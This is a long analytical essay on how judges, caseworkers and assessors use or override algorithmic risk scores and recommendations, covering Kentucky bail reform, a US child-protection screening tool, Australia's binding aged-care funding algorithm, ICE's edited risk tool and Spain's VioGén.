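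Doctors see many alerts, including warnings about drug combinations they routinely prescribe and monitor safely. They learn to expect false alarms, and choosing "will monitor" from a list takes a second or two. When nobody reads the reasons, giving one soon becomes a formality. An explanation is harder to treat that way when a manager may read and question it, even if the form looks much the same.

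The box for reasons therefore doesn't prove that caseworkers defer to IPIC. But several of the conditions that help doctors resist alerts may be missing, since IPIC makes its recommendation before the caseworker has judged the case, and the caseworker may never have met the person concerned. To find out how much the box matters, the Home Office could remove it for some teams, or require a reason for acceptances as well, and compare how often staff rejected recommendations that a later review found to be wrong.

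## Does a recommendation change decisions beyond the score itself?

Agencies usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so if reviewers' decisions change, it is hard to tell which of the two caused it. Kentucky introduced them separately. Its bail judges already had access to defendants' risk levels in June 2011, when a new law attached a recommendation to some of those levels but not others.

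### A phone call and a cut-off

Judges in Kentucky usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours after a defendant arrives at jail, a pretrial officer calls a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged incident, and the judge decides in a few minutes. The defendant isn't on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge.

The judge's main choice is whether to demand money. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, a defendant given money bail stays in jail until someone pays the full amount, pays 10 percent of it or pledges property worth twice the full amount, depending on the terms. State law forbids judges to use money bail to punish or detain people, but anyone who can't pay still stays in jail. McKay describes a man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges who couldn't pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in custody before his trial.

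The risk level came from the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. The state's pretrial agency had chosen the points for each answer by fitting a regression to its own records, and an officer could add them up by hand. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and officers told the judge only the level.

A defendant with a settled address and a job might have another case pending (7 points), a misdemeanour conviction (2), a missed court date in an earlier criminal case (2) and a history of drug abuse (2). He would score 13, which is moderate. If he had also missed court over a criminal traffic offence, he would score 14 and the officer would describe him as high-risk.

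The new law, House Bill 463, took effect on 8 June 2011. It recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges now received official advice to be lenient with a defendant who scored 13 points but no advice about one who scored 14, although the scoring had not changed.

Legislators who wanted to reduce the number of people in jail set a generous cut-off. About 90 percent of cases fell below it, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

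The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level during the call, which had previously been optional, and this complicates the comparison.

### Separating the advice from the label

Albright studied the first bail decision in about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring formula stayed the same. House Bill 463 also directed police to issue citations for many misdemeanours instead of making arrests, so she left those offences out to keep the kinds of case the same before and after the reform. The court data recorded only risk levels, so she rebuilt each score from its components.

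Albright first compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, a method known as difference-in-differences. The share of lenient decisions, meaning those without money bail, rose by 15 percentage points or slightly more from 31 percent in low- and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise in high-risk cases. The difference measures the reform's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Albright found no sign that they were already diverging, but she had less than three months of data from before the reform.

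The second comparison looks at defendants close to the cut-off. After the reform, 16 percent of those just above it received a lenient decision, and the rate was 12.7 percentage points higher for those just below it. The recommendation doesn't account for the whole gap. The word "high" may alarm a judge more than "moderate" does, and the defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points, or about 40 percent of the 16 percent rate just above the cut-off.

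This subtraction would fully isolate the effect of the recommendation only if judges had heard the risk level as often before June 2011 as they did afterwards. Otherwise, part of the 6.2 points would reflect the label. To estimate how much, Albright looked at the lower line, between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in lenient decisions there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after it. The label's effect before the reform was therefore about 80 percent of its effect afterwards, which she takes to mean that judges had been using it in about 80 percent of cases.

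Let R be the effect of the recommendation and L the effect on a judge of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", both in percentage points. The label was new in the remaining 20 percent of cases, so:

R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

The label's effect, L, is at least 0 if the milder label never makes judges stricter. If the label explained the entire gap before the reform, L would be 6.5 divided by 0.8, or about 8.1 points. With L between these two values, the recommendation's effect, R, must be between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which means the recommendation raised lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30 to 40 percent.

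That range accounts for uncertainty about the label but not for sampling error, which is substantial because few cases predate the reform. It also assumes that judges who had not used the risk level would have reacted to it as the others did, and that judges had used it equally often at both lines. The data can't confirm either assumption.

Earlier versions of the study had a higher headline figure of 50 percent, which appears in Albright's slides and McKay's January 2025 article. The April 2025 paper still reports 50 percent for all low- and moderate-risk cases and 40 percent for cases near the cut-off, but these are estimates before it adjusts for judges who had not been using the risk level.

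A simpler check supports the adjusted result. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and scored 0, with no convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. A judge can easily see that such a person is low-risk without a label, yet lenient decisions in these cases rose from 66 percent to about 81 percent after the reform.

Older research on sentencing guidelines supports the same conclusion. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases where someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Among otherwise comparable cases, the mistaken recommendations affected the sentences judges imposed.

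### Why the jails barely emptied

Megan Stevenson's earlier paper, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), makes the reform look much less effective. If judges had followed the recommendation every time, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to a summary by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). It rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of these defendants, overruling the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

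Most of the apparent conflict with Albright comes from the choice of outcome. She counts decisions not to demand money, whereas the 4-point rise concerns people who actually left jail, including those who paid. Putting the two sets of figures together gives a rough idea of what happened to every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants:

| Outcome | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
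| The judge asks for no money | 31 | 46 |
| The judge asks for money, but the defendant still gets out | 32 | 21 |
| The defendant stays in jail | 37 | 33 |

The table is only an illustration, because it counts everyone who owed no money as released and the two studies cover somewhat different cases and periods. But it shows how 15 more lenient decisions could free only 4 more people. The other 11 would have got out anyway, either by paying or because a judge later relaxed the terms, as Kentucky judges can do when a defendant has not paid within 24 hours. The recommendation may have saved those 11 people money and shortened their time in jail by a night or two.

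According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson's study found that release without having to post bail rose by 13 points in the months after the reform, close to the 15-point rise Albright found.

A recommendation can lead to a large relative increase in leniency even if judges still reject it in most cases. The 30 to 40 percent increase that Albright found is relative to a small base. Even after the reform, judges granted release without money bail to only about 29 percent of defendants just below the cut-off, although the state had recommended it for all of them.

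Finally, the studies cover different periods. Albright's data end in June 2013, but Stevenson followed the reform for longer and found that more than half of the 13-point rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told The Intercept. Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, which may have contributed to the decline. Either way, Albright's estimate is best read as the effect in the first two years, which may not have lasted.

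To overrule the recommendation, a Kentucky judge only had to give the officer on the phone a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. The judge did not have to complete a form or persuade a supervisor. In the override-threshold model, the burden of an override was therefore close to zero, which helps to explain why judges overruled the advice so often. It also makes Albright's result more striking, because the advice changed some decisions even though overruling it required no paperwork.

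Easy overrides also let judges apply the recommendation unevenly. Some granted release without money bail to more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. Albright's slides report that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores, though the April 2025 paper doesn't repeat this finding.

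Virginia saw a similar result in sentencing. In 2002 it adopted a risk assessment to identify the 25 percent of nonviolent offenders at lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac found that the diversion rate among eligible offenders went from 34 to 33 percent, and that the median judge diverted only about 40 percent of those the tool recommended. These figures show judges ignoring both the score and the recommendation, but they can't separate the effects of the two because Virginia introduced them together.

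### Does the recommendation protect the judge?

Albright attributes the Kentucky result to official advice reducing judges' liability, meaning their exposure to blame. Her model assumes that judges care only about their reputations. Their reputations suffer when someone they released without money bail misses court or is arrested again, but not when they had required money bail, because they then seem to have been right to be strict. Detaining a person also has some downside for the judge.

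A recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's view of the defendant, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a judge sees a 20 percent chance that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest if released without money bail, and a 50 percent chance that money bail would keep him in jail. The judge counts the criticism after a visible mistake as a loss of 10 and a detention as a loss of 3. The expected loss is 2 for leniency and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge demands money. If the legislature recommends leniency and takes some of the blame, the loss from a visible mistake falls to 7. The expected loss from leniency is then 1.4, and the judge no longer asks for money.

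The same numbers illustrate why the recommendation often doesn't change the judge's decision. For a defendant with a 35 percent chance of misconduct, the judge's loss from leniency would be 2.45 even after the recommendation, and the judge would still require money bail.

Albright tests this model against a theory in which recommendations matter only for what they reveal about risk. Judges who already know the risk level would learn nothing from a recommendation derived from it, so that theory predicts no change. Decisions did change, which counts against the theory. It doesn't follow that liability was the reason, because several other explanations also predict a change:

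- "Moderate" tells a judge how a defendant ranks but not how likely he is to miss court. A judge might reasonably infer from the recommendation that moderate risk is lower than it sounds. This explanation works less well for people charged with a misdemeanour who scored 0.
- A judge may follow the recommendation out of respect for a statute, with no thought of blame.
- In a call that lasts a few minutes, a judge may simply go along with whatever the officer suggests. Old habits can't explain a sudden rise in lenient decisions, but judges can pick up new ones.

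The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website is more cautious. Albright writes there that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions" and that algorithms can affect decisions through preferences as well as predictions. This wording could describe a judge who thinks it wrong to defy the legislature as well as one who worries about headlines.

Albright's evidence on liability is anecdotal. Court observers in New York heard judges say that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, critics called for the district attorney's removal after a man given low bail went on to kill, and complained in part that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. These cases show that officials and their critics use recommendations to assign blame, but not how much of the change in Kentucky came from that.

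If liability matters, a recommendation should influence judges more when the public is watching them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the extra compliance brought little public benefit.

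This fits Albright's account, because a judge who releases someone against official advice has more to lose shortly before an election. But judges could also simply be getting stricter with everyone. Stevenson and Doleac point to research showing that judges hand down harsher sentences as re-election approaches, and a stricter judge will agree with more recommendations to detain, whether or not she pays attention to them. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether judges also follow release recommendations more often before an election. Under the liability theory they should, because following the advice protects them from blame whether they detain or release. If judges are only getting stricter, they should follow release recommendations less often.

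Interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts suggest that they use risk scores selectively. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that the judges, who faced heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, invoked scores in some pretrial hearings and not in others, using them to legitimise punitive decisions. Some of these judges may have decided on detention first and cited the score afterwards. If so, the score changed how they justified the decision but not the decision itself, and a high rate of agreement with the tool would overstate its influence.

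A recommendation may also give a judge less political cover when it favours the defendant. A Kentucky judge could tell voters that the legislature had recommended release, but they could reply that the decision was still hers, and they could vote her out. That might be one reason the effect faded, although nobody has tested this. Stevenson and Doleac make a related comparison with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after bail reform. The governor appoints judges there, and two successive governors championed the reform, so judges who released defendants were pleasing the people with power over their careers. But the reform also changed much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of appointing judges rather than electing them.

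### When staff see a score without advice

Kentucky added advice to a score, whereas a county in the western United States gave its child protection staff a score with no recommended action. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied the county's results in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each representing one child on one report of abuse or neglect. Vaithianathan also helped develop Allegheny County's tool.

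The county's tool is a machine-learning model that uses 460 inputs to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years. It relies mainly on the family's history with child protection and does not use the new allegation. From December 2021, a supervisor leading a screening meeting could see a score from 1 to 20, a colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high". The team had about 15 minutes for each report and could dismiss it, send it for an informal assessment or order a formal investigation. Managers told supervisors to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise to work as before.

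Because of a technical fault, the software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, so Haim and Vaithianathan could compare decisions made with and without it. They conclude that access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to pursue low-risk reports, and somewhat more likely to choose the informal assessment when they did pursue a report. They found no effect on higher-risk reports, and the other effects weakened over time.

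These modest findings need caution. Haim and Vaithianathan describe their method as difference-in-differences, which requires knowing how morning and afternoon teams compared before the tool arrived. But they acknowledge that timestamps from that period were too unreliable to tell the two teams apart. After the launch, morning teams pursued 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, even though the average risk score was the same, and this difference may have existed before the tool. The main regressions use only 6,845 observations, and some results depend on the choice of statistical controls. In the version with the most controls, use of the tool is associated with a formal investigation rate about 6 points higher in the very low band, the reverse of what the overall conclusion suggests.

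Haim and Vaithianathan also checked whether staff treated the coloured bands as advice. A family just inside the "very high" band has almost the same predicted risk as one just below it, but the screen turns from orange to red. Teams pursued more reports and ordered more formal investigations for families just above that line, so red may have worked as a recommendation to investigate. At the other three boundaries, there was either no effect or, between "very low" and "low", a small drop in the share of reports pursued. Investigations in Allegheny County likewise barely changed where the screen showed "high" without a default.

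The weakening is harder to interpret than in Kentucky because supervisors consulted the tool more over time. They may have learned which families tend to score low and begun to dismiss those reports without looking. They may equally have read the score out of duty and then ignored it. The size of the effect doesn't show whether they had learned something lasting from the tool or it had stopped mattering to them.

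Haim and Vaithianathan see a dilemma for agencies, because a tool that staff are free to ignore may change very little, while one that changes more may need a rule to enforce it. They suggest that a county could investigate every report in the "high" and "very high" bands by default, unless the team overrides the default and gives its reasons. That would resemble Allegheny's protocol for high scores, but the county's tool would have the same weakness as Allegheny's first model, which also left out the new allegation.

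## What happens when options or overrides are removed?

In Allegheny County, a supervisor can dismiss a report that the software has set for investigation if she explains why. Australia did not give its aged care assessors an override when it launched a new home care programme on 1 November 2025. They interview the applicant, sometimes for three hours, and record what they find. An algorithm then sets the level of funding, and the assessors must accept it even if they think it is wrong.

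### From an interview to a funding level

The programme, Support at Home, subsidises services such as cleaning, cooking and gardening so that older people can keep living at home. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a national digital form. Depending on the answers, the assessor also completes one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, such as those for memory or mobility. According to HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged care news site, the software then assigns one of eight funding levels. A second algorithm determines how urgent the case is. An assessment delegate makes the formal decision to approve the services and the funding level.

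The government says that the funding algorithm follows rules and is not artificial intelligence. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the algorithm. The first covers what a person can and can't do, and the second covers how well existing help meets their needs. The third covers "compounding factors", which make the person's care more complicated than that of others with similar needs. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers, but an official wrote in an email that the third consists of regression equations, which the Rules omit. The algorithm is therefore partly a set of written rules and partly a statistical formula.

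Suppose a woman of 84 can't shower or cook by herself, and the daughter who helps her every day is about to move to another city. An accurate assessor has to record that the woman currently gets the help she needs, which presumably lowers her funding. The assessor can describe the daughter's plans in a text box, but the algorithm doesn't use free text. Within weeks the funding may be far too low, even though the formula has worked as designed. Because every answer on the form is correct, the assessor can't fix the problem by correcting the form and would need an override.

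### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool's result while the department was developing it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a trade-press report on a 2026 Senate hearing, describes a small 2022 trial in which assessors tried the form on actors playing older people, with the override available. A national trial followed in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments in three months, which gave the department the data for its funding levels.

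The department asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether those data were good enough. The consultants mainly considered whether the data could support a system that would run alongside existing funding assessments in its first year without setting the funding itself. They advised that such a system should normally run for a while before it affects anyone's funding. They also said that their opinion was subject to an important limit, which was that a person might still make the final decision. In its later talking points, the department cited the "over 22,000 assessments" to answer worries about the loss of clinical judgement, although Taylor Fry's review of those assessments had expressly excluded the question of whether the system could work without that person.

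It is unclear when the government decided to remove the override. According to The Medical Republic, officials told the hearing that the decision dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. But HelloCare found that a May 2025 guide for assessors, issued a year after that budget, still allowed them to adjust the tool's results. Either the guide was out of date when the department issued it, or the decision was less settled than officials later suggested.

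Assessment organisations learned of the final position very late. The released papers include a script for calls to them on the eve of the launch, which told them that a revised manual would come out the same day. According to the script, when an assessor recommends someone for ongoing home support, the tool's result, such as level 5, "must be accepted". The department based this on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets criteria for each level and, in the department's reading, does not let assessors choose a different one.

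The override button stayed in the software, and assessors could still use it to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home for someone who wasn't also getting ongoing home support. The manual told them not to use it to move a person from, say, level 3 to level 4. If they pressed it, the software prompted them for a reason, as the Home Office's IPIC tool does, but no reason could justify an override for ongoing home support.

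From the first day, the department also planned to monitor how often assessors used the button and to raise any use outside the guidance with their employers as part of "contract management". It promised to be supportive and educational while everyone adjusted, but the employers had a lot to lose. The department awarded five-year assessment contracts worth $1.5 billion in December 2024, according to the national audit office (ANAO) page *Aged care single assessment system*. An assessor who pressed the button for a client's sake could therefore create a problem between her employer and its main customer.

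### What is left for the assessor to decide?

Senator David Pocock asked officials this question at the hearing. Julia Atkinson, who runs home support operations at the department, replied that the delegate was a "check and balance" who made sure that assessors had filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the record described the person accurately.

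On this account, the assessor is responsible for describing the person accurately, which matters because a careless description would produce the wrong level. But this is a much narrower responsibility than deciding how much help someone needs, and nobody at the assessment is responsible for the amount of money that follows from the description. The funding decision has reached the fourth step on Albright's spectrum, where a rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome. The assessor can't set the tool's result aside, so it is no longer just a default.

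In February, an MP asked the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, whether the reforms amounted to "robo aged care". Rae defended them by saying that the algorithm relied on the assessor's input and did not replace it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because the 84-year-old woman's assessor supplied every input and still couldn't act on what she knew about the daughter.

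Officials gave a better answer about free text. Assessors had valued the text boxes in the trials, and once they know the funding level, they use their notes to draw up a support plan. The notes can therefore affect how an older person spends the money, but not how much she gets. That could matter a lot to someone whose funding is about right, but it does little for someone whose funding is two levels too low.

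The department also ruled out overrides for First Nations people, and suggested that assessors use culturally appropriate tests within the form, such as the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment. Taylor Fry found that very few people took this test in the first half of the 2023 trial, before the department reminded assessors of its importance. The suggestion is sensible, but the trial may have provided little evidence on how well the funding levels fit people who need the test.

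### The case for a binding result

Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, told the senators that the old system "wasn't working" and that people with similar clinical needs got very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 percent of the old Home Care packages at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 percent. Pugh added that $4 billion had built up unspent in people's packages, which he took as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

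Differences in need are unlikely to explain all of a gap that wide, but the department would need to compare similar people to know how much they explain. A jurisdiction where only the frailest people apply for a package would have a high share at the top level even if its assessors were strict. The figures also can't show whether the generous assessors or the strict ones were making the mistake.

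The unspent money is even weaker evidence, because people can leave funding unused when they can't find anyone to provide the service. Rae later blamed a lack of capacity among providers for a separate $1.4 billion underspend, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, an automated summary of an ABC news story.

Scarcity is a stronger argument. According to the same summary, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026. If the budget is fixed, an assessor who sees a client's distress and moves the client up a level leaves less for the people in the queue, whose distress she doesn't see. A formula at least applies the same test to everyone, and a sympathetic assessor or a persistent family can't change it.

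This supports strict limits on overrides but doesn't show that there should be none. The department could have capped them at one level, as South Australia's child protection form does, or required a second clinician to agree. It could also have published each organisation's override rate and investigated the outliers. Any of these would have addressed a 60 percent share at the top level while leaving room for unusual cases. The released papers are heavily redacted, so the department may have considered and rejected such options, but its public case compares the binding formula only with the wide discretion of the old system.

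The formula also makes funding consistent only in the sense that people with the same answers get the same level. Different assessors may still record different answers for the same person. Officials told the senators that about 24 percent of assessments took place over the phone, where an assessor can't watch someone get out of a chair. Pugh acknowledged that the tool was "only as strong as the information entered into it".

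### What happens when someone disagrees?

The department prepared an answer for staff who asked what would happen if the client, the assessor or the delegate disagreed with the result. Under this answer, the client or a registered supporter could ask for a review within 28 days, but there was nothing for the assessor to do. A delegate who found an error in the record could request a correction within 42 days, but that wouldn't help an assessor who had recorded everything correctly and thought the level was absurd.

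So frail clients or their families, rather than trained assessors, had to dispute a level they disagreed with. An assessor has seen hundreds of cases and can tell when a level looks wrong. A client may never have heard of the eight levels, and has four weeks to find out which one she should have got and write to the department. Some of the people with the strongest cases, such as those with dementia and no family nearby, are among the least likely to write.

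By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had registered around 800 requests for review. It had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24, or 13 percent. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, an article on a consumer guide's website, gives later figures. By early June 2026 there had been 989 requests, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25, and the department had finalised 606 of them:

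| Result of the review | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

The published outcomes add up to only 541, which leaves the last row unexplained. The shares are arithmetic from Liao's figures.

This table could support either side of the argument, depending on which requests are counted. The department changed the decision in 22 percent of all the requests it finalised, but most of those never reached a verdict on whether the decision was right. Among the 224 that did, it changed 132, or 59 percent, which is a high rate for a process promoted mainly for its consistency.

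It isn't an error rate for the tool, though, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have something wrong with their result. The figures also don't give the reasons for the changes. If the reviewing official has to apply the same rules, as the department's reading of section 81-10 implies, many of the changes probably came from new or corrected answers rather than a judgement that the formula was wrong. The 215 withdrawals are just as hard to interpret, since some people may have got what they wanted through a fresh assessment and others may have given up.

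Officials could not tell the senators how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome, and nobody seems to have counted. When staff can override a result, the agency gets a record of cases where a trained person thought the formula was wrong, and can later check who was right. The department lost most of that information when it forbade overrides, just as the formula's results became binding. It said it would monitor the algorithm's outcomes, but the distribution of funding levels can look stable even when people are assigned the wrong level.

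Such a list might have revealed the tool's problems with motor neurone disease earlier. The disease can take away a person's movement and speech within months. Scarr, in *Senate Speech*, raised the case of someone with the disease who had sought more support and received a result from the tool that alarmed him. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly failed to identify such cases as urgent, and that on 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. The pathway may well help them, but it came seven months after the launch and covers only one diagnosis. An assessor with an override could have acted on the first case she saw.

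### The Ombudsman's report

On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in a report that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) lists among his main points that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the algorithms' decisions, even when they judged an outcome clinically inappropriate, and that the public had no adequate explanation of how answers produced results.

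He wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. If he is right, the October 2025 script's assurance that the new limits rested on "clear legal guidance" deserves less weight than the assessment organisations probably gave it.

Anderson also found that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which an automated system wrongly calculated debts. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

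He said that without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in one of the released emails that the algorithm was not a black box, because independent experts could scrutinise it. The two statements are compatible, because the official meant that the formula was simple enough for an expert to follow, and the Ombudsman meant that outsiders didn't have it. A family trying to contest a funding level can't use a formula they can't see, however simple it is. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

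UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian, also reports that the department had not ensured that the companies carrying out assessments met the quality-control terms of their contracts, or checked that every assessor held the required clinical qualifications. These findings cast doubt on the department's plan to monitor overrides through the same contracts. A binding formula depends entirely on good inputs, so the department had more reason than before to check the people who supply them.

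The investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received a wrong one, a large gap that limits what critics can conclude from the report. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French account of the report, makes the same point. It describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease. The system had assigned her a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs, but the article rightly adds that one such case can't be used to judge the whole system. Orange City Life's statement that many outcomes were inappropriate therefore goes further than the evidence the investigation gathered.

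In its defence, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25, which it said had informed changes to the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. His objection has merit. Data from earlier versions can help an agency build a good formula, but they can't show how a later formula performs when nobody is allowed to correct it.

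### Where should a new override sit?

Anderson recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when an outcome was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

The government moved slowly towards some human review before the Ombudsman reported in October. In June the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of his department's tool, but Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported that it would not cover human oversight of the decisions. Opposition senator Anne Ruston meanwhile proposed a bill that would let qualified assessors vary a result and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm had got it wrong. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking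 Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported that the Senate passed the bill although Labor opposed it, and that Rae promised a mechanism of the government's own. When the Ombudsman reported, the law still gave assessors no power to override the tool.

Under the escalation process announced in July, assessors can refer a doubtful result to the department. The department also lets them reopen and amend a finished assessment. Critics quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called this a workaround, since the algorithm still turns the amended answers into a level. A further review route, for exceptional circumstances, should open in January 2027. The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority, and expects to publish it in the first half of that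 year.

These routes give back some of the assessor's discretion, but the department makes the final decision. An assessor with an override could change the level on the day of the visit, whereas one who escalates a case has to persuade someone in the department who hasn't met the client, and the client presumably waits in the meantime. Limiting escalation to "exceptional" cases may also exclude ordinary mistakes. A man dying of motor neurone disease would surely qualify, but a woman who got level 3 and should have got level 4 might not, although mistakes like hers could be far more common.

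Central review has an advantage over giving each assessor an override. A small team would see cases from the whole country, so it could apply one standard and notice recurring faults. That would address the department's worry about unequal treatment more directly than returning discretion to thousands of people. The advantage depends on how many cases the team can handle. The ordinary review process left 383 of 989 requests unfinished in its first seven months.

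A Senate committee sided with the assessors in November 2026. According to Head Topics, its inquiry into Support at Home made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let a person override the algorithms during assessment. The senators argued that the tools often underestimated people's needs. Labor's members reserved their position. The report is interim, and the committee extended its inquiry for another year, so the government can wait for the independent review before it responds.

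None of the inquiries has separated the harm caused by the missing override from the harm caused by the programme's other problems. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT, long waits, co-payments and rising prices as things that too often speed up older people's decline. An override would have given some people a higher level of funding, but it wouldn't have helped them find a provider or shortened the queue.

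### A tool that can't recommend release

United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) kept the override but removed one of the recommendations its risk tool could make. When ICE arrests someone whom the law doesn't require it to detain, its officers decide whether to hold that person during the immigration case. In 2013 they began using the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide. This points-based tool rates how dangerous a person is and how likely they are to abscond, and at first it could recommend either detention or release.

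In 2017 ICE removed the recommendation to release from its risk tool. Like Hassan Travis in New Jersey, someone with the lowest possible ratings could no longer get a recommendation in his favour. ICE said that its officers could still depart from the tool. But an officer who wanted to release a low-risk person could previously just agree with the tool's recommendation, and now she had to act without one that supported release.

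Lawyers for people held by ICE's New York office used figures from the agency's records to challenge its detention practices in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action filed in 2020. Between 2013 and June 2017, the office released about 47 percent of the people the tool rated low-risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3 percent. In 2020, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction and ordered the office to consider each person individually, as the law requires. The injunction was based on what the plaintiffs were likely to prove and was not a final ruling.

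The fall in releases is too large to attribute confidently to the software alone. In Kentucky, adding a recommendation for leniency raised lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30 to 40 percent, whereas in New York, releases of low-risk people fell by more than 90 percent. The new administration had told ICE in early 2017 to detain many more people, and officers who knew this might have stopped releasing anyone, whatever the tool recommended. If so, the edited tool made the paperwork match a policy that officers were already following. It still made the policy harder to see in any one case, because each file now contained a risk assessment that recommended detention.

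The order covered one field office and dates from 2020, so it is not evidence of how ICE uses the tool today. But it does show that a formal power to override may make little difference in practice. New York's officers had that power throughout, yet they released about 3% of the people their tool rated low-risk.

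## What does a low override rate show?

Political pressure may explain why ICE's New York officers so rarely departed from their tool. In most systems, the reason for a low override rate is harder to find. Spanish police keep the automatic result in 95 percent of domestic violence cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas concludes that the decision is "being left to an algorithm", but the rate could be just as high if officers studied every case carefully and usually agreed with the tool.

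### Spain: officers can only raise the level

Spanish police use the tool, VioGén, to estimate how likely a victim of gender violence is to be assaulted again by the same attacker. An officer enters the woman's answers to a set questionnaire, and the software returns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". She has a right to police protection if the level is medium or higher, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

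According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time at the lowest risk level. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor's movements or guard her house. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist in charge of VioGén since its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch that the formula was a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to answers linked to repeat violence in earlier research. He declined to disclose the formula.

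AlgorithmWatch attributes the 95 percent figure to a 2014 study, but Eticas lists it among the findings of an audit that it decided to carry out in 2021. Eticas had offered the Spanish government a free internal audit, but nothing came of the offer, so it worked from outside by reverse engineering. It may well have repeated the 2014 figure rather than measured a new one.

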